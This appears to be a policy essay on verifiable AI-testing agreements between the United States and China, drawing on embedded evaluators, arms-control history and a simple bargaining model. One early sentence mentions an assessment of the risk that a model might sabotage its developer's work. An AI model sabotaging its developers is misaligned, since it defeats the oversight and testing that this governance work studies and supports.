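An evaluator can also compare what a company tells the public with what it writes privately. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Earlier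 in the year METR (2026) had read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

These arrangements depend heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will work in its offices and decides whether they get any further access they request. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

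The writer SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR's staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but METR lacks those supervisors' legal authority.

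### What two rival states would need

Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a shorter version. Two governments could use the same division. Evaluators would show their full report to the government of the country where they worked and send the other government only a short confirmation:

> We confirm that testers checked whether the model released on March 3 could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They tested it with and without its safeguards and finished before its release. The developer kept a record of the findings. We saw all the records we asked for.

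Without the last sentence, a refused request would be invisible. Evaluators would need the right to report a refusal even if they could not describe the records. They would also need a fixed text, so that nobody could add a helpful explanation that revealed more than both governments had agreed to.

Neither government would be likely to accept a team made up only of the other's evaluators. METR is American, and a Chinese official who read Gyges's criticism would have even more reason to distrust the organization. Mixed teams, with members from both countries and perhaps a neutral one, would be more credible but would also bring a rival's citizens into a laboratory. Each government would want to reject individuals it suspected of spying. If it could reject everyone, it could stop the checks, so the two sides might agree on a pool of evaluators in advance and limit how many each could reject.

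The evaluators would also have to stay independent when the two governments are in dispute. The governments could split the cost of paying them equally and appoint them for a fixed period, with no right to dismiss them early. The evaluators would need rules against moving straight into a job at a company they had checked. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Such an agreement would still not stop a government from shutting the evaluators out, just as China and the United States have both suspended military talks, but everyone would know that the government had done so.

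The staffing would be manageable. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If every check took that long, checking the leading state's twenty models a year in the earlier example would require about twelve full-time evaluators, and checking the trailing state's two would require just over one. Confirming that a test took place should be quicker than estimating the speed of a company's research.

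The Open Skies Treaty offers a partial model for protecting secrets during inspections. Its members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country below could first inspect the aircraft to check that it carried only the agreed sensors and that they could see no more than agreed, or it could supply its own aircraft. For AI evaluations, both governments could inspect the evaluators' software beforehand and run it only on the developer's computers, so that the evaluators could not copy the model.

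*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies verification methods as one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking compliance with limits on such tests. American and Chinese evaluators could begin with an open-weight model that both countries already have, and see whether they agreed on what counted as a completed test.

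### The intrusive alternative

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement with much stronger checks. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations (FLOP) in total, and would approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the upper limit.

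To enforce the agreement, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, intelligence, electricity-use data and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also restrict research that could produce superintelligence with less computing power, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

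Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A ban needs such intrusive checks because each side must confirm that forbidden training is not happening anywhere. A state that promised to test models only has to show that the tests took place, and it holds the records that would prove it. This works well for released models, because everyone knows they exist. If the promise also covered models that companies use only internally, a government could show perfect records for five models and hide a sixth. Evaluators would then need a way to learn what companies were training, and might have to count chips after all.

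### Secret cheating on biological weapons

Since 1975 the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited all its members, including rivals, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq still had secret programmes, as the R Street Institute points out.

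Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after senior scientists defected. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

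The United States had meanwhile complied with the treaty. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. That supports Sheehan's view that governments are most reliable when a safety measure already suits them. But American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of a large part of the Soviet programme, later wrote that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

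This history applies only partly to AI. Soviet leaders thought secret weapons might win them a war, while skipping a safety test would save a company some weeks and computing power. A government would gain less by cheating on a duty to test, but it could cheat more easily. A secret weapons programme needs laboratories, staff and storage, and can have accidents that kill people nearby. A government could cheat on a duty to test just by letting companies do the work badly, which a court or inspector would have trouble telling from incompetence.

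### National reports on nuclear safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety more closely resembles a shared promise to test. Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, and both China and the United States are parties. It covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Each state remains responsible for the safety of its own plants but accepts general duties, such as assessing a plant before it operates and keeping the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power.

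No international inspector checks compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Every three years, each government reports on how it has carried out its duties. Other members read the report, send questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The debates are confidential, which lets officials admit problems they might otherwise hide. The United States has more than ninety operating reactors and Armenia has one, but each writes one national report under the same rules. The arrangement is much like procedural reciprocity, except that members have to explain themselves to one another.

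It is hard to show how far these reviews have changed conduct, since governments also improve safety because of domestic pressure, accidents elsewhere and advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Japan's experience is discouraging. For years Japan took part in the reviews while its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which was hard to reconcile with the duty to separate regulation from promotion. Other governments could criticise this arrangement in the reviews but could not end it. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011.

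After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have strengthened the duty to prevent and limit radioactive releases, including at older plants. The convention's members could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a nonbinding declaration of principles instead. Even governments that wanted safe reactors found a shared process easier to accept than a more demanding standard.

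An AI agreement could copy the reports and questions used in nuclear safety reviews. The process might work less well at first, because nuclear regulators share decades of technical standards and AI testers do not. Nuclear operators also have little reason to fear that a foreign power company will overtake them if they admit a fault, whereas American and Chinese AI companies compete with each other and their governments regard some of the technology as military. But a review between two governments every six months could keep up with AI better than one every three years, and China has already accepted this form of scrutiny for nuclear safety, where the effects of mistakes can cross borders.

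### How AI companies have kept their promises

AI companies have made voluntary promises that resemble those an American-Chinese agreement might contain. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to have their models tested before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric for eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

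The researchers relied on what companies had made public, so the scores measure visible compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but never described its precautions would score zero, and companies have good reason to say little about security. A secret duty to test would have the same problem, because an outsider could not tell whether a government had fulfilled it.

The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do so. A study of the promises' effect would need to compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not, or follow the same companies from before they signed. Even that comparison could mislead, because large companies that already cared about safety were probably more likely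 to sign.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had frameworks in place by then, but Z.ai does not appear to have published one in time. One company is weak evidence about China, and Z.ai may have relied on the government's mandatory rules instead. Still, the example shows that companies can make the same promise and act very differently when nobody enforces it.

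In a more recent case, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12, 2026, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the White House Accord's vaguer pledge to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's. Critics could identify the shortfall within days because Altman had named a standard and the evaluators had published their terms.

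Governments are probably somewhat less reliable than these findings suggest. American companies made their promises partly to a government that could regulate them, and employees, journalists or customers may expose a broken promise. No higher authority can regulate the United States or China, and both can classify the evidence. Unlike companies, however, the two governments can watch each other through their intelligence services, and either can suspend its own compliance if the other cheats. The threat of suspension is weak for testing, because a government that stopped testing its models would put its own citizens at risk.

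OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second, broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Its terms will give some indication of whether public criticism can bring a company closer to keeping an unenforceable promise.

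## When does an equal procedure leave both sides better off?

Two governments will sign the same promise to test their AI models only if each expects to gain more than it gives up. A small model shows how both can gain even though the promise costs them different amounts and protects them unequally. It uses invented numbers, which do not estimate what the United States or China would really gain. A state signs if:

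d × s + v > c + e

- d is how much the agreement raises the chance that the other side takes a precaution, here a thorough test before release.
- s is the value of that precaution to the state, which is 10 for both states.
- v is any other gain, such as recognition as an equal.
- c is the added cost of complying.
- e is the cost of exposure, meaning the harm to a state when the other side learns about its systems.

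Suppose both states promise to test but keep their results secret. The leading state expects the promise to raise the chance that the trailing state tests properly by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. Its own companies already run most of the tests, so the burden of complying is only 1, and it gains 2 overall. The trailing state gets less safety from the deal because the leading state would probably have tested anyway. Its d is only 0.1, which is worth 1. But it values recognition at 4, and the burden of building up its testing is 3, so it also gains 2.

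| Agreement | State | d × s | v | c | e | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | Leading | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Procedure only | Trailing | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Results disclosed | Leading | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Results disclosed | Trailing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Empty clause | Leading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty clause | Trailing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the states also had to disclose their results, each would test more reliably, so d would double. The leading state would lose 2 through exposure and still gain 3. The trailing state would lose 6 by revealing where its models are weak and how far behind they are, so it would refuse. The leading state could not profitably pay it to agree, because the payment would have to exceed the leading state's gain of 3.

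An empty clause, such as a promise to test "as it deems necessary", does not change what either state does. The trailing state still gains 4 from signing as an equal, but the leading state gains nothing, so it has no reason to sign unless its officials want an agreement to announce.

The leading state would therefore prefer disclosure, and the trailing state the empty clause. Testing in secret is neither side's first choice, but it is the only one of these agreements that benefits both. In talks about testing, the leading state is likely to ask for more information and the trailing state for looser wording. Their positions could reverse in talks about an incident channel, where American laboratories would have the most to report.

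### What would break the bargain

The leading state gains only if the promise changes what the other side does. If d falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the promise brings the leading state no net gain. Americans who expect China to cheat would put d even lower. The gain also disappears if testing delays releases enough to raise the leading state's losses from 1 to 3, or if its officials see treating the rival as an equal as a loss of 2.

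The trailing state's gain depends mostly on recognition. If the value of recognition, v, falls from 4 to 2, the state breaks even. With no recognition, it would take on a burden of 3 for extra safety worth 1. It might also fear that a promise to test would turn into a duty to disclose. If it could not withdraw, a 40 percent chance of this would cancel its expected gain, because a 40 percent chance of losing 3 offsets a 60 percent chance of gaining 2.

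Recognition also comes mostly when leaders sign the text, while the burden of testing recurs every year. If the trailing state received all 4 in the first year, it would gain 2 that year and lose 2 in every later year, so by the third year it would have lost more than it had gained. The agreement would probably last longer if it offered recognition regularly, for example through an annual meeting that the two countries take turns chairing.

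### Checks that reassure without endangering

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals keep building weapons when both would save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own country in a war. Sometimes no level of openness is enough to reassure one side without endangering the other.

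In the invented example, exposure is the only reason disclosure fails. If e were zero, the trailing state would gain 3 from an agreement to share results and would sign it. Coe and Vaynman similarly prove that two states in their model can always make a deal if inspections don't affect how a conflict between them would go.

Inspections did have such an effect in Iraq. The country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the inspections could have revealed how his guards protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Americans could make the same mistake if China refused to show its AI test results, since a government might test thoroughly and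 still have reasons to hide the results.

Strong states can also fear exposure. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because foreign spies could see such large ships under construction, so inspections were unnecessary. Open-weight AI models are a little like battleships because foreign testers can examine them without permission.

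American and Soviet negotiators on intermediate-range missiles eventually found a way to make inspections reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not safely accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

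*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Technologies with both civilian and military uses need more intrusive checks, because it is harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Coe and Vaynman find that less monitoring is needed when the temptation to cheat is weaker. Skipping a test is less tempting than secretly building a weapon, so a promise to test might survive with few checks, although it would also achieve less than a limit on weapons.

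### Why keeping an easy promise proves little

States keep most of their international agreements, but this may be because they choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They are responding to scholars who concluded from the high rate of compliance that punishment hardly matters, and who attributed violations mainly to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or events outside a government's control. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who hears few mistakes from an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals by three-quarters and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

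Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A threat to suspend the agreement for two periods can protect a cut of 5 percent. Even a threat to end it permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the deal.

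They cite American-Soviet agreements as examples of shallow promises. The missile limits of 1972 froze the number of land-based launchers at existing levels and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. A later agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent.

By this measure, an empty clause on AI has no depth, and both governments could keep it perfectly. A promise to test in secret has some depth, but it can be deeper for one state than for the other. In the invented example, the leading state changes little and bears a burden of 1, while the trailing state has to build up its testing and bears a burden of 3. Chinese officials could therefore learn little from a perfect American record about whether the United States would keep a more demanding promise, such as delaying a dangerous model by six months.

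Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves. They also acknowledge that the 1987 missile treaty and later cuts in nuclear forces went deeper without enforcement provisions. However, Soviet politics was changing so much that it is hard to know what the Soviet government would have done without those treaties.

The choice of procedure can improve compliance, as it did with oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could check for the equipment, and ports could detain ships that lacked a certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Each government could do something similar for AI by forbidding companies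 to release a top model without a tester's certificate.

### What the model leaves out

The formula covers a single decision to sign, but each government would also have to decide every year whether to comply. Suppose recognition continues to be worth 4 a year. The trailing state could save 3 by secretly skipping one year's tests. If the other side found out and ended the agreement, the trailing state would lose its net gain of 2 in every later year. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, it expects to lose 0.6 for each of those years. It therefore gains by cheating unless it expects the agreement to last more than five more years. If the chance of discovery were 75 percent, the expected loss would equal the saving after two years.

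Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a related problem in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to develop a dangerous technology. Restraint is harder to sustain if new abilities stay hidden for a time, because a company that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Testing in secret has a milder form of the same weakness.

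A good record can build confidence over time. Kaplow argues in a 2022 article on nuclear nonproliferation that states comply only if others do, and that an institution's record helps them judge whether others will. But a record without violations gives little reassurance if violations would have stayed secret. Outside evidence that tests took place would therefore become more valuable the longer an agreement lasted.

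A new government may not honour its predecessor's promises. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations with a government that might lose the next election. They mention the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples of this risk. Chinese officials could reasonably expect less from a promise that the next American president might drop.

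Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political change can also make agreements more likely, because it makes rivals less certain about each other's intentions. States that had expected only cheating may then risk a deal, but they want extensive monitoring. States that had already expected cooperation are content with light reporting. If this is right, Washington and Beijing may trust each other too little to accept a promise without checks, unless both think cheating would do little harm.

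The leading and trailing states could also change places. If the United States fell behind, it would gain 1 from Chinese testing. But if it still lost 1 from its own testing and put no value on recognition, it would gain nothing overall. The same wording would still apply to both countries, but the agreement would no longer leave both better off.

The model also assumes that disclosure does not affect how hard the two sides compete. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide, but may compete harder when they discover that it is narrow. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that showing a trailing state how far behind it is could make it less careful. This is weak evidence about governments, because the experiment used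 a short, artificial race and the researchers had not planned the analysis that linked players' positions to their choices.

### Staged disclosure, help and review dates

Staged disclosure would start with information that reveals little. Suppose each state had to confirm, after releasing a model, which dangers it had tested for. If this raised the leading state's d to 0.4 and the trailing state lost 1 from exposure, the leading state would gain 3, as much as it would from full results. The trailing state would still gain 1 overall. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar method in inspections under the New START treaty, where a soft cover over the front of a missile let inspectors count its warheads without seeing their design.

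The harm from disclosure also depends on who receives the information. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory whose safety warning may reveal its progress to a competitor. In the paper's numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, the figure falls to 8 percent.

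Under an agreement between two governments, the reports would go directly to the competitor. A neutral body could receive them instead and disclose only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman suggest such monitors for arms control but warn that one side might infiltrate them, as the CIA reportedly did with inspection teams in Iraq.

Help with testing would lower the trailing state's costs. Suppose the leading state spent 1 on training testers and sharing materials. If this cut the trailing state's costs from 3 to 1 and raised the leading state's d to 0.5, the leading state would gain 3 and the trailing state 4. But shared methods might also strengthen the trailing state's models. If the resulting harm to the leading state exceeded 1, it would do better not to help. Help would also not overcome the fear of exposure, because the trailing state would only break even on an agreement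 to share results even if testing cost it nothing.

Review dates would let the two governments change the terms as their positions changed. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) found that the typical agreement in a random sample has a fixed duration, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements. One reason, according to her earlier model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, is that states prefer to limit an agreement's length and renegotiate after some experience when they do not know who will gain more from it.

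*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how quickly the terms of a stricter agreement could go out of date. In Gan's model, two countries pause their most advanced AI development while their computing power keeps growing. A country that cheated could therefore catch up faster as the pause went on, leaving the other less time to respond. In one illustrative example, cooperation can last almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. Gan does not count the harm from exposure, which would probably shorten these periods.

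A promise to test would not run out this way, because neither country stops developing AI. But the trailing state might become more willing to share as it caught up. If its loss from exposure under full disclosure fell from 6 to 2, it would gain 1 from sharing results and could agree to it at the next review. By then, the leading state might also care more about the trailing state's tests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races for risky technologies, finds that a trailing state that is not very capable holds off using such a technology unless it catches up.

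A short notice after each test seems the best of these repairs to start with. It adds some evidence of compliance, takes little effort and requires no sharing of methods. Help makes most sense where the trailing state wants to test but lacks the skill or money. Reviews could accompany either, but they would give both governments regular chances to leave. If the agreement expired unless both renewed it, a quarrel over Taiwan near the renewal date could end it. It would be safer to let the promise continue unless one side gave notice of withdrawal, and to use reviews only to change its terms.
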